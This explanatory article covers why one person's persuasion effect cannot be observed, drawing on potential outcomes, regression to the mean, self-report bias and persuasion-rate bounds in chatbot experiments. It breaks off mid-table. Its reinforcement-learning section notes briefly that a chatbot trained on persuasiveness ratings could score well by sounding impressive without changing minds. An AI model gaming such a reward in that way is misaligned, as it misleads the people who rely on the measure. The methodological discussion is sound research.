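# Why one person's persuasion cannot be observed, and what that means for reinforcement learning

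## What is a persuasion effect, and why can it not be seen in one person?

A persuasion effect is the difference between a person's attitude after a persuasive message and the attitude they would have had at that time without it. Political scientists and psychologists have long measured such effects for leaflets, advertisements and doorstep canvassing, and now also measure them for conversations with chatbots that run on large language models. The measurement also matters for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is meant to reflect persuasion, engineers need to know how much of a person's change in opinion the system caused.

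Suppose that Ana rates a policy at 40 out of 100, talks about it with a chatbot for ten minutes, and then rates it at 55. The chatbot's effect is the difference between 55 and the rating she would have given at that same moment without the conversation. Nobody knows what that rating would have been. It might not have been 40, perhaps because the first question set her thinking, or because she picked 40 without much care. If it would have been 50, the chatbot raised her rating by 5 points, but if it would have been 60, the chatbot lowered her rating by 5 points, even though it rose from 40 to 55 over the conversation.

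Statisticians write Y(1) for the attitude a person would report with the conversation and Y(0) for the attitude the same person would report without it. The individual effect is the difference between these two potential outcomes, Y(1) − Y(0). Ana's Y(1) is 55. Her Y(0) is the counterfactual, the potential outcome that did not happen. Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, a draft chapter for a statistics textbook, insist that an effect compares two outcomes for the same person at the same moment. A before-and-after difference therefore does not define an effect, though it may be useful as evidence. Experiments still usually collect before-and-after ratings. In the studies behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, participants rated a political issue on a 0–100 scale, went through their assigned conversation or message, and immediately answered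 the same questions again.

### From crop yields to opinions

The idea of potential outcomes dates to 1923, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman considered how a farmer could compare several crop varieties on a field of many plots. *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, Dabrowska and Speed, 1990), the English translation of his work, assigns every plot an "unknown potential yield" for every variety, although the farmer can sow only one variety on it. Neyman pictured one urn per variety, each holding one ball per plot with the yield written on it. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes that plot's balls disappear from all the others.

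The margin of error for a comparison of two varieties depends on the correlation between their yields on the same plot, which is unknown because we can never observe both yields on one plot. Neyman advised assuming a perfect correlation, and accepted that this might make the margin too wide.

Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended this way of thinking to research on people, including research without random assignment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, later named the obstacle the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit, such as a person, a plot or a machine, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit.

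Holland stressed the word *observe* because people do sometimes know an individual effect with reasonable confidence. If a lamp comes on when someone flicks a switch and goes off when they flick it back, they can conclude that the switch controls the lamp. Holland spelled out the two assumptions behind that conclusion. The response must not depend on when the test takes place (temporal stability), and the earlier test must not affect the later one (causal transience). Opinions fit both assumptions poorly. Ana's view of the policy may change with the week's news, and if the conversation persuaded her, she will still remember its arguments when the experimenter returns to see what she thinks without them. Causal transience would require the conversation's effect to wear off completely between tests, but persuasion is usually meant to last.

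Researchers disagree about how bad it is to test the same person twice. Imbens and Rubin treat Ana today and Ana tomorrow as different units, and call it a fundamental mistake to regard them as one. Gelman (2026), in the comments to *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, objected that applying one person's result to another requires assumptions, just as applying Monday's result to Tuesday does. He complained that statisticians, himself included, teach that only the average can be estimated and then treat that average as if it were an individual effect. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a coach who wants to advise one golfer would learn more from watching that golfer play a hole 100 times than from watching 100 golfers play it once. That seems right for golf, but it applies poorly to persuasion, because the first attempt to persuade someone is meant to change them.

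### Six people with both answers showing

Imagine an all-knowing observer who can see both potential outcomes for Ana and five other people. The numbers are invented.

| Person | Age | Y(0), without conversation | Y(1), with conversation | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | under 40 | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Ben | under 40 | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Chloe | under 40 | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Dev | 40 or over | 45 | 45 | 0 |
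| Elif | 40 or over | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Farid | 40 or over | 55 | 75 | +20 |
| Mean | | 45 | 55 | +10 |

The average effect is the mean of the individual effects, here 10 points, but nobody in the table has an effect of 10. The conversation had no effect on Dev and a negative effect on Chloe.

A conditional average effect is the same mean within a group of people who share some recorded trait. It is 5 points for the three people under 40 and 15 points for the others. Researchers sometimes call this average an individual effect, particularly when the list of traits is long. That name is wrong because a person's own effect can differ from the group's average. Chloe's effect is −10, but her group's average is +5. The average also depends on which trait is used. Suppose that Ana, Chloe and Dev follow politics closely and the other three do not. Ana's group then has an average of about −1.7, compared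 with +5 when people are sorted by age. Both averages are correct, and a person has one for each way of sorting people.

An experimenter without the all-knowing observer's view draws lots to decide who talks with the chatbot. Ana, Chloe and Elif do, while Ben, Dev and Farid form the control group, which gets no persuasive conversation. The experimenter sees only one number for each person. The last two columns give two sets of individual effects that fit these numbers as well as the true set does.

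| Person | Y(0) | Y(1) | True effect | Same effect for all | Large, opposed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ? | 55 | +5 | +10 | −20 |
| Ben | 30 | ? | +20 | +10 | −20 |
| Chloe | ? | 60 | −10 | +10 | +40 |
| Dev | 45 | ? | 0 | +10 | +40 |
| Elif | ? | 45 | +25 | +10 | +40 |
| Farid | 55 | ? | +20 | +10 | −20 |

The people who talked with the chatbot average 53.3 and the control group averages 43.3, so the estimate is 10 points, which is exactly right only by luck. There are 20 ways to pick three people out of six, and with these numbers the estimates range from −11.7 to +31.7, with a mean of exactly 10. The estimate from any single draw can be wrong, but random assignment doesn't tend to err in either direction, and with thousands of participants the estimates vary little.

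It works because of a piece of arithmetic that Holland placed at the centre of what he called the statistical solution:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Calculating the left side requires both outcomes from each person, while the right side requires only one average from people who had the conversation and another from people who did not. These can be different people, as long as chance alone decided who had the conversation. If people choose for themselves, the equation still holds, but the averages we observe no longer estimate its right side. For example, if the three people who would have liked the policy most without the conversation (Chloe, Farid and Ana) choose to chat about it, the difference between the groups is 31.7 points, more than three times the true average effect.

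Comparing the two groups reveals the average effect but little else. In the table's last column, three people gain 40 points and three lose 20, but no comparison of the groups can distinguish this from a case in which everyone gains 10. Post and van den Heuvel (2022) explain in *On the distribution of individual causal effects of binary exposures* that describing how effects vary from person to person requires knowing how Y(1) and Y(0) are related within the same person. Data cannot determine that relationship without further assumptions, though they can set some limits on it.

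If the conversation had the same effect on everyone, the average effect would equal each person's individual effect. Holland noted that researchers can check this in part by splitting the population into groups. If the group averages differ, the effect is not constant, and if they agree, it may be. But agreement is weak evidence, as an example in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)* (Vegetabile, 2021) shows. Each person's effect is 1 + x + z, where x is a recorded trait and z is an unrecorded one. In one version of the example, z averages −x at every value of x, so the conditional average effect is 1 for every group that an analyst could form from x. The individual effects still vary widely, and about 36 percent of them are negative, as calculated from Vegetabile's numbers.

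### What the average takes for granted

The comparison of groups relies on two further assumptions, which statisticians together call the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. As Imbens and Rubin state them, the first is that a person's potential outcomes do not vary with the treatments other people receive, and the second is that no treatment has different versions that lead to different outcomes.

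People break the assumption about others by talking. If Ana goes home and repeats the chatbot's best argument to Ben, who is in the control group, Ben's rating is no longer the one he would have given if there had been no chatbot. Even with two people and two treatments, each person has four potential outcomes and six possible comparisons between them. This is probably a small problem in online survey experiments with strangers. The assumption is less plausible for a chatbot in public use, whose users often argue with each other.

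A persuasion effect is defined for a single version of the treatment, but a chatbot writes a new text for every person. The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* varied the language model and its training, whether participants had a dialogue or read a fixed message, whether the system used personal data, and which of eight rhetorical strategies it followed. Even when all of these are held fixed, no two dialogues match word for word. The usual solution is to define the treatment as a conversation with a particular system under particular settings, and to count the exact wording as random variation within that treatment. The average effect then applies to the system as it was when tested, and retraining the system changes the treatment.

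An effect is always relative to some alternative, so the control condition needs to be defined as clearly as the treatment. In the experiment for *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group, a quarter of the participants, chatted with the bot about travel. Half of the twelve topics concerned how chatbots and people interact, so chatting alone might have shifted opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise gave its control group conversations on neutral subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, and estimated average effects relative to that group. These comparisons isolate the effect of the persuasive content. If the control group had just waited, the difference would also include the effect of having a friendly chat with a machine.

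A good model of who talks to whom improves the estimate of the average effect, but Ana's Y(0) remains unknown. The epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman considers SUTVA mostly unnecessary because analysts can now model spillovers between people directly, a view Gelman cites with approval. She may well be right about estimating averages, but modeling spillovers doesn't make an individual's effect observable.

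### Better questions and bigger samples

Better measurement would not make the effect observable. A 0–100 rating is crude and people answer carelessly, so a longer questionnaire might measure Ana's 55 more precisely, as might a future device that reads attitudes straight from the brain. But neither could measure the attitude of the Ana who did not have the conversation, because she does not exist. Imbens and Rubin make the same point about taking an aspirin for a headache, where replacing a yes or no with a ten-point pain scale does not alter the fundamental issues.

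Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, separate five sources of variation in a recorded score: traits on record, unexplained differences between people, differences between runs of a study, chance in how a person responds on the day, and measurement error. A better questionnaire reduces only the measurement error. Chance in a person's response also makes the individual effect less definite than the notation Y(1) − Y(0) suggests. Suppose Ana might have scored either 55 or 52 after the same conversation in two otherwise identical worlds. "Her effect" could then mean the difference between her scores with and without the conversation in one such world, or the average of that difference over many. Bynum and colleagues find that reasonable definitions can disagree even about whether the effect on the same unit is positive or negative.

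Adding participants does not help either, because each new person also has one observed outcome and one missing. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, worked out what an arbitrarily large randomized experiment could show about individuals. For an outcome with two values, such as signing a petition or not, a person's individual effect is +1 if they sign only because of the conversation, 0 if they would have done the same either way, and −1 if they would have signed but the conversation put them off. Zhang and Richardson looked for a range guaranteed to contain the effect for at least 95 percent of people, however the two outcomes are paired within individuals. If between 5 and 95 percent of people sign in each group, the only such range is −1 to +1, which includes every possible effect. The uncertainty about the average, however, shrinks steadily as the sample grows.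 A very large study can therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt that a chatbot persuades people on average, but not whether it persuaded Ana.

### What a learning algorithm receives

A learning algorithm gets its data one conversation at a time. The rule the system uses to choose its next reply is its policy, which here is a language model. An episode is one complete run of the task, in this case one conversation with one person. At the end of the episode, the algorithm receives a reward, a number whose average it is designed to increase. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward is the person's final rating of the policy proposal. Over many episodes, the algorithm adjusts the language model to make the kinds of replies that came with high rewards more likely.

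Ratings from 0 to 100 are never negative, so using them directly as rewards would reinforce almost every conversation. Most algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward over recent episodes. With a baseline of 53, Ana's conversation counts as +2 and Elif's, which ended at 45, counts as −8. Subtracting a baseline can reduce the noise without changing what the algorithm learns on average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the replies being evaluated.

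Ana's chatbot may have sent her eight replies but received only one number as a reward. Working out which replies deserve credit for that reward is called credit assignment. Because conversations with people are slow and expensive, engineers often train a reward model, a separate model that learns from past episodes to predict the reward for a reply or a whole conversation, so that the policy can train on its predictions.

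Reinforcement learning works very well on mathematics problems with known answers. If the model answers 84 and the answer is 84, the reward is 1. A blank answer would score 0 on every problem, so the counterfactual is known in advance. The engineer can also pose the same problem a hundred times without earlier attempts affecting later ones, so Holland's conditions for the light switch hold here too. A model can still guess 84 by luck, but repeated attempts soon expose a guesser that is right only 3 times out of 100.

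Ana's 55 has no such known zero, and we cannot return her to her state before the conversation and try again. The number combines what she would have thought anyway with what the chatbot added, and we cannot separate the two. In the invented table, the three people who talked with the chatbot ended at 60 (Chloe), 55 (Ana) and 45 (Elif). The chatbot's effects on them rank in the reverse order: it raised Elif's score by 25 points and Ana's by 5, and lowered Chloe's by 10. An algorithm given only the three final scores as rewards would rank the conversation that lowered Chloe's score as the best.

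## Can a person's own answers reveal how far they were persuaded?

Ana gave two ratings, 40 before the conversation and 55 after it, so an obvious repair is to reward the chatbot for the 15-point rise instead of the final score. This helps, because the algorithm no longer credits the chatbot with opinions that people brought with them. But the rise is the sum of the effect on Ana and a background change that would have appeared anyway:

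55 − 40 = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − 40]

The all-knowing observer knows that the chatbot's effect on Ana was 5 and the background change was 10, so two thirds of her rise had nothing to do with the chatbot. Everyone else knows only that the two add up to 15.

The background change mixes drift with measurement error. Drift is a real change of mind that would have happened without the conversation. Measurement error is the gap between a person's attitude and the number they happen to give for it, and each rating has its own error. The wish to please the researcher causes a different problem, because it gets counted as part of the effect. If Ana moves the slider up because the chatbot was friendly and plainly trying to persuade her, her reported Y(1) rises although her attitude has not. A control group shows the average background change but not how many people changed their ratings to be polite,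 because nobody tried to persuade the control group.

### Why low scores rise by themselves

Measurement error does more than blur the change score. It makes low scores tend to rise on a second test and high scores tend to fall, a pattern that statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose that ratings average 50 in the population and have a reliability of 0.8, which means that lasting differences between people account for 80 percent of the variance in scores and momentary noise for the rest. For someone who first scored 20, the expected score on a retest is

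50 + 0.8 × (20 − 50) = 26

even if nobody tries to persuade them in between. Some people who score 20 have a settled attitude of about 20. Others have a higher attitude and gave an unusually low answer that day. The opposite mistake, an unusually high answer from someone with a still lower attitude, is rarer because fewer people have attitudes that far from 50. Unusually low answers therefore predominate among the 20s, and most of them will not recur. By the same formula, a person who scored 80 should come back at 74. A chatbot that argues for the policy would collect 6 unearned points from the opponent and lose 6 points from the supporter.

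These numbers are similar to those in real experiments. Among the 1,500 participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), starting attitudes averaged about 50 on a 0–100 scale, with a standard deviation of about 25. If their ratings had a reliability of 0.8 and followed a bell curve, people who first answered 40 would average 42 on a retest. Nearly one in five of those people would answer 55 or more without any conversation, so Ana's rise could easily be noise.

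An analyst might correct for this by crediting the chatbot with 55 − 42 = 13 points. But people regress towards the mean of the group they resemble, which may not be the whole population. If Ana belongs to a party whose members average 30, the same formula gives a predicted retest score of 38, and the chatbot is credited with 17 points. Neither figure is close to her true effect of 5, because both replace her missing Y(0) with a group's average.

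Regression to the mean matters most when researchers recruit people for their extreme answers. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, chose students who firmly believed or disbelieved that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Between 7 and 11 weeks later, the students read a text for or against spanking and rated the claim again on the same 9-point scale. Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' ratings, so that a low number meant a firm view on either side. Students who read a text against their view moved from 2.23 to 4.02. Students who read a text that agreed with them also softened, from 2.06 to 2.48, although the text gave them no reason to. Subtracting this 0.42 from the first group's 1.79 leaves 1.37 points as an estimate of the persuasion. Even that may be too high, because reading a text they agreed with could have hardened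 the second group's views and hidden some of the regression.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a similar problem in *Just the Facts*, which studied how chatbots talk people out of conspiracy theories. They kept only participants who rated their chosen theory at 50 or above, so ratings were likely to fall somewhat even without persuasion. In their second experiment, 203 people therefore had a conversation about something unrelated, such as cats versus dogs.

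They also checked whether the rating procedure itself could produce the fall. Participants normally wrote out their evidence for the theory before they rated it, which might have changed their confidence. The statement they rated often included that evidence too, so a lower rating could mean they had given up one argument but still believed the theory. The effect remained when participants rated the theory before writing out their evidence, and when the statement left their evidence out.

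In another condition, Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Participants who wanted to please the researchers should then have reported a larger change, but the effect did not depend on whether people had been told. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because disclosure can also provoke resistance, which could have cancelled out any eagerness to please. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosure reduced persuasion.

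The first answer is still worth collecting. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* collected it but generally measured the effect by comparing the treatment and control groups' answers after the conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, used the first answer to predict the later one and looked for differences between the groups beyond that prediction. This method estimates from the data how far people regress to the mean, whereas subtracting the first answer from the later one assumes that someone who starts at 20 would otherwise have stayed at 20. The choice between these two methods made little difference to the study's results, as expected with random assignment, because regression to the mean then affects every group alike.

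### Asking people what changed their minds

Ana may not be able to report accurately how far the conversation persuaded her, though pollsters often assume that people can. During Alabama's 2017 Senate race, one firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29 percent answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, doubt that the allegations attracted these voters. More plausibly, they supported Moore anyway and used the question to say so. Psychologists call this response substitution, because people are asked how their attitude changed and instead report the attitude itself.

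If this explanation is right, people should report less change once they have had a chance to state their level of support. Graham and Coppock tested this by asking a random subset of respondents for that level first. Those respondents were less likely to say that the information had changed their view. According to the *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, the drop was 13.5 percentage points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents, although the last two figures are imprecise.

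Graham and Coppock propose a counterfactual question instead. Respondents first report their current attitude, knowing the information. They then imagine that they did not know the information and answer the same question. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives Y(1) minus the person's own guess at Y(0).

To test such guesses, they used information that few respondents had heard before and randomly withheld it from some of them, so that they could compare the guesses with an ordinary experimental estimate. One item was an accusation of sexual harassment against a little-known Republican state legislator in Minnesota. Both numerical rows in the table use a 7-point scale of support.

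| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about change | 87% "less likely" to support him | 57% "no change" |
| Counterfactual question | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Randomized experiment | +0.02 | −2.01 |

Answers to the direct question suggested that the accusation hurt the legislator mainly among Democrats. In the experiment, he lost support among Republicans and almost none among Democrats, who presumably had little support to withdraw. Answers to the counterfactual question correctly showed that the loss was mainly among Republicans, but they showed only about half of that loss. They also showed a loss among Democrats that the experiment did not find.

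Graham and Coppock made 20 such comparisons, covering ten pieces of information and two parties. The direct question gave the wrong direction in 12 of them, and the counterfactual question did so in 3. In two of those three, both the experimental and the counterfactual estimates were too close to zero for the direction to mean much, and the third is the Democrats' result in the table. The counterfactual question was less reliable for size than for direction, since its estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in 6 of the 20 comparisons.

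All of these checks concern averages. Suppose that half of a group overstates its change by 10 points and the other half understates it by 10. The group's average is then right even though every individual answer is wrong. An experiment could not expose these errors, because finding them would require knowing the true effect on each person. Graham and Coppock therefore interpret the answers as people's beliefs about how the information affected them.

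The choice of question can even reverse the apparent effect. In *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,011 Americans in June 2023, soon after Donald Trump was indicted for allegedly mishandling classified documents. They randomly gave each person one of the two question formats. Among Republican primary voters who got the direct question, 43 percent said the indictment made them more likely to vote for him and 16 percent said less likely. Those who got the counterfactual question put their chance of voting for him at 64.1 percent on average and guessed it would have been 65.7 percent without the news, an effect of −1.6 points. An experiment could not settle the matter because more than 90 percent of the public had already heard about the indictment, leaving few people whose attitudes could be measured before they heard the news.

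A year later, a large panel survey came closer to settling a similar question. It interviewed roughly 6,000 Americans every four weeks, and one round was under way on May 30, 2024, when a New York court convicted Trump of falsifying business records. About 38 percent of that round's respondents answered before the verdict and the rest after it. Among people who had supported Trump a month earlier, support was 1.5 percentage points higher in the group that answered after the verdict, a difference well within chance. Yet 60.5 percent of these supporters said the conviction had made them much more likely to vote for him.

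Panel members had also answered the counterfactual question before the verdict, so their answers could be checked against their later support. About 10 percent of Trump's supporters had said that they would vote for him after an acquittal but not after a conviction. If they were right about themselves, their support should have fallen to zero after the conviction. But their support was already lower than other supporters' before the verdict, at about 66 percent compared with 94 percent, and the gap barely changed afterwards. They seem to have been weak supporters who used the question to say that their support was weak, another case of response substitution.

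This test was harder than the one Ana would face, because Trump's supporters had to predict a reaction and she would only have to look back on one. Another difference is that the panel compared opinion after the verdict with opinion while the outcome was still uncertain, whereas the question compared a conviction with an acquittal. That probably doesn't explain the failure, because the researchers found no effect even among supporters who had not expected a conviction.

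People remember their old views as closer to their new ones than they were. Wolfe and Williams asked students to recall their original ratings. The group that had moved from 2.23 to 4.02 recalled starting at 3.58, so they remembered only about a quarter of the change. Regression to the mean may explain some of this 1.35-point error, since the original ratings were probably too extreme, but students who had read a text on their own side were off by only 0.42. Ana has an easier task because she gave her first rating ten minutes ago. But if she repeats that 40 when someone asks what she would have thought without the chatbot, comparing her answer with her new rating just gives the before-and-after difference again.

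### Treating the same person twice

In a crossover trial, medical researchers compare each patient with herself. She takes a drug in one period and a placebo in another, in random order, with a break in between for the drug to leave her body. The design suits stable illnesses and short-acting drugs, which come close to meeting Holland's two conditions for learning about one unit by testing it repeatedly. A similar break would not clear an argument from Ana's head.

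Suppose that she would rate the policy at 50 without the conversation and 55 with it, and that she forgets nothing. If she has the neutral conversation first, the two ratings are 50 and 55 and their difference is the true effect of 5. If she has the persuasive conversation first, she answers 55 both times and the difference is 0. Averaging the two orders over many people like Ana gives 2.5, half of the true effect. More generally, if a fraction c of the effect carries over into the second period, the average over both orders is

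effect × (1 − c/2)

Randomizing the order cancels steady drift but not carry-over from the first period. Discarding the second period gives an unbiased estimate, but it leaves an ordinary comparison between two groups. A longer break between periods helps only if the effect fades, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* treats lasting attitude change as one of the premises to confirm before its main analysis.

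It is better for Ana to see the neutral version before the persuasive one, because then the persuasive version can't affect her rating of the neutral one. But for one person this is the same as the before-and-after design, so if her rating drifts for some other reason, the change is still counted as persuasion.

Testing one person on many issues solves part of the problem. Ana could discuss 40 issues with a chatbot, with 20 chosen at random for persuasive conversations and the rest for neutral ones. The difference between her answers on the two sets estimates the average effect of the persuasive conversations on her, which a single conversation can't provide. It doesn't reveal the effect on any particular issue, since she may be easier to persuade about parking charges than about taxes. The estimate also assumes that one conversation doesn't affect the next, but by the twentieth Ana may be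 tired or may trust the chatbot more than she did at the start.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) used a short version of this design to compare human and AI writing. Each of 7,996 readers rated five political propositions before and after reading five paragraphs, one of which was a control text on a topic such as coral reefs. Its statistical model allowed for differences between readers and between propositions. This works well for averages over thousands of readers but reveals little about any one of them. With the noise assumed earlier, the difference between one reader's average change after the four ordinary texts and their change after the control text would have a standard error of about 18 points. Even with 20 texts of each kind, the standard error would be 5 points.

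### Feeling persuaded

Some researchers ask people how persuasive a message was instead of measuring their attitudes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which combined seven studies, warns that such ratings may overstate persuasion because people give socially desirable answers or judge a hypothetical situation. When a study reported several outcomes, the meta-analysis used the one closest to an actual change in belief or behavior.

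Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, measured both persuasiveness ratings and attitude change in the same conversations. Each of 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Participants learned only halfway through that the chatbot might receive this data.

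In the first half, access to the bodily data raised the chatbot's rated persuasiveness from 2.33 to 3.75 on a 7-point scale. After the disclosure, the advantage shrank to 0.33 points and ratings fell overall. Attitudes showed no comparable drop. Across both halves, people moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data. One participant whose mind had not changed told the researchers, "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid."

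Rated persuasiveness and attitude movement are therefore separate outcomes, though probably related, since access to the data increased both. The evidence is thin because the study had only 24 participants, all recruited through a university, and could have missed a real drop in attitude movement. The disclosure also always came between the second and third conversations, so the lower ratings may reflect the order of the conversations rather than the disclosure. Wei and colleagues fixed the order because of the crossover problem, since people who know about the monitoring cannot go back to not knowing.

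The attitude results also need care because regression to the mean would look just like persuasion. Participants chose topics on which they held a clear position, and the chatbot always took the other side. In the 93 conversations that did not start at the neutral midpoint, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 37, away from it in 12 and not at all in 44. Every participant had persuasive conversations, so the study cannot show how many of those 37 shifts would have happened anyway. Comparing the two conditions is more informative because regression to the mean affects both equally. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the bodily data and 12 of 46 without it.

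Wei and colleagues did not use heart rate and pupil size to tell whether someone had been persuaded. They treat both as ambiguous context, not as direct measures of emotion. Ana's heart might race because she is impressed, annoyed or nervous about the headset. Even a perfect reading of these signals would leave her Y(0) missing.

### Noise and bias

The important difference between these signals is whether the chatbot's words can cause their errors. Careless answers, drift and regression to the mean do not depend on which conversation a person is randomly assigned, so they cancel out on average when researchers compare the groups. The rating after the conversation is therefore a usable but noisy signal, and adjusting for the first rating reduces the noise. The raw change score is just as usable in such a comparison, but it does not measure the effect on one person. Repeated conversations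 on different issues can also provide a usable signal of how far one person is persuaded on average, as long as carry-over between issues is small.

Direct questions about change, recalled starting attitudes and ratings of persuasiveness are biased measures of the effect, and collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. A chatbot could earn high persuasiveness ratings by sounding impressive without changing anyone's mind. The counterfactual question is less biased than the direct one, but it missed about half of the Republican loss in the Minnesota example, so it is a poor substitute for a control group. Politeness can inflate even the rating people give after the conversation, and comparing them with a control group that talked about cats won't show by how much.

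## How many people were persuaded, if only the average is known?

Suppose the survey ends with a yes-or-no question about the policy instead of a rating. In the control group, 40 percent of people say yes, and among those who talked with the chatbot, 50 percent do. The groups are so large that chance hardly matters. The average effect is 10 percentage points. The chatbot could have produced it by changing 10 percent of people's answers from no to yes and none from yes to no, or by changing 50 percent from no to yes and 40 percent from yes to no.

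Each person belongs to one of four types, depending on how they would answer with and without the conversation. Let d be the percentage of people who would say yes without the conversation but no after it.

| Type | Without conversation | With conversation | Percentage of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven away | yes | no | d |
| Yes either way | yes | yes | 40 − d |
| Converted | no | yes | 10 + d |
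| No either way | no | no | 50 − d |

The control group shows that 40 percent of people would say yes without the conversation. If the conversation drives d percent away, the other 40 − d percent must say yes either way. In the treated group, 50 percent say yes, so the converts are 50 − (40 − d) = 10 + d percent. The rest say no either way.

None of these percentages can be negative, so d lies between 0 and 40. The chatbot therefore converted between 10 and 50 percent of people and drove away between 0 and 40 percent. Every value of d in that range fits the survey results.

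The same reasoning works for any two shares. If a share a of people would say yes without the conversation and a share b with it, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share who say yes either way ≤ min(a, b)

The overlap between two groups cannot be bigger than the smaller group, and the groups must overlap if their sizes add up to more than the whole population. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, after Wassily Hoeffding, who published them in 1940, and Maurice Fréchet, who published them in 1951.

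The average effect sets a minimum on how many people were persuaded. In the second experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. That increase is the share who signed because of the conversation minus the share who didn't sign because of it. So, apart from sampling error, the conversation persuaded at least 19.7 percent of participants to sign, and more if it also put some people off signing.

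### The persuasion rate

A message can only convert people who are not already on its side. Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, therefore define the persuasion rate as the chance that someone who would otherwise have said no says yes:

persuasion rate = P[Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0]

Here 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. In the example, 60 percent of people would have said no without the chatbot, and it converted between 10 and 50 percent of everyone. The persuasion rate is therefore between 10/60 and 50/60, or between 16.7 and 83.3 percent.

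If the chatbot drove nobody away, d is 0 and the rate is exactly 16.7 percent. Economists call this assumption monotonicity, and persuasion researchers also call it no backlash. Jun and Lee prove that the rate equals its lower limit only if the assumption holds. The lower limit is valid even without the assumption, so reporting 16.7 percent may understate the persuasion rate but will not overstate it.

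Who counts as unconverted depends on the outcome being measured. The persuasion rate for signing a petition includes supporters who have not signed it, but the rate for attitudes excludes them because they already support the cause. In the petition experiments, effects on signing appeared mainly among people who already supported the cause, while effects on attitudes appeared mainly among people who did not.

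### When only some people get the message

So far, everyone assigned to the chatbot has talked with it. Outside such experiments, researchers can usually offer a message but cannot make people read or watch it. Many economists then use a measure that Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in a 2007 study of Fox News. It starts with the share of people who said yes with the offer, minus the share who said yes without it. It divides that by the difference between the two groups in the share who received the message, and then by the share of people without the offer who said no.

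Jun and Lee show that this measure mixes two populations. Dividing by the difference in exposure gives the average effect among people who take up the message when it is offered, but the share who said no is calculated from everyone.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Researchers invite half of a sample to talk with a chatbot, half of the invited people accept, and nobody else has access. Everyone who accepts would have said no without the conversation, while 80 percent of the people who decline say yes. The conversation converts half of the people who have it, so 65 percent of the invited group say yes, compared with 40 percent of the uninvited group. The usual measure gives 0.25 / (0.5 × 0.6), or 83 percent, although the true share is 50 percent. If the conversation had converted 80 percent of the people who had it, the measure would have been 133 percent.

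Impossible rates like this occur in practice. Jun and Lee recalculated the measure for an experiment that gave Chinese students access to the uncensored internet. Across 11 outcomes, the median "persuasion rate" was 101 percent and the highest was 193 percent.

How much researchers can learn about the true rate depends on what they can observe. The table applies Jun and Lee's formulas to the invented example, assuming no backlash.

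| What researchers observe | Persuasion rate for everyone | Rate for people who accept an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and answer for the same person | 41.7–58.3% | 50% |
| Exposure and answers in separate surveys | 41.7–100% | 50–100% |
| Answers only | 41.7–100% | 41.7–100% |

The rate for everyone includes people who declined, and nobody knows how they would have reacted. The rate is lowest, at 41.7 percent, if the chatbot would have converted none of them, and highest, at 58.3 percent, if it would have converted all of those who said no. The usual measure, 83 percent, is above this upper limit. Because ballots are secret, voting researchers often have to combine local election results with a separate survey of who watched or read the message.

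Jun and Lee also reanalyzed an experiment that offered people in Virginia free subscriptions to the *Washington Post*. They estimated that regular newspaper reading had a persuasion rate between 7 and 63 percent for voting Democratic in a state election. Among people who read regularly only because of the offer, the estimate was 81 percent, and the usual measure gave 110 percent. The 81 percent estimate is very uncertain. The data covered 701 people, and even an 80 percent confidence interval ran from 12 to 100 percent.

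When everyone receives the treatment they were assigned, the usual measure equals the lower limit on the persuasion rate. Online experiments with chatbots come close to this, because researchers pay participants to have the conversation. A campaign that puts a chatbot on its website can't be sure that every visitor will talk to it.

### Ratings from 0 to 100

When people answer with ratings, a large experiment shows what ratings they give with and without the conversation, but not which two ratings belong to the same person. If we had both lists of invented ratings for Ana and the other five people, but without the names, we could match the lists in many ways, including these two.

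| Y(0), from low to high | 20 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1), matched in the same order | 45 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 75 |
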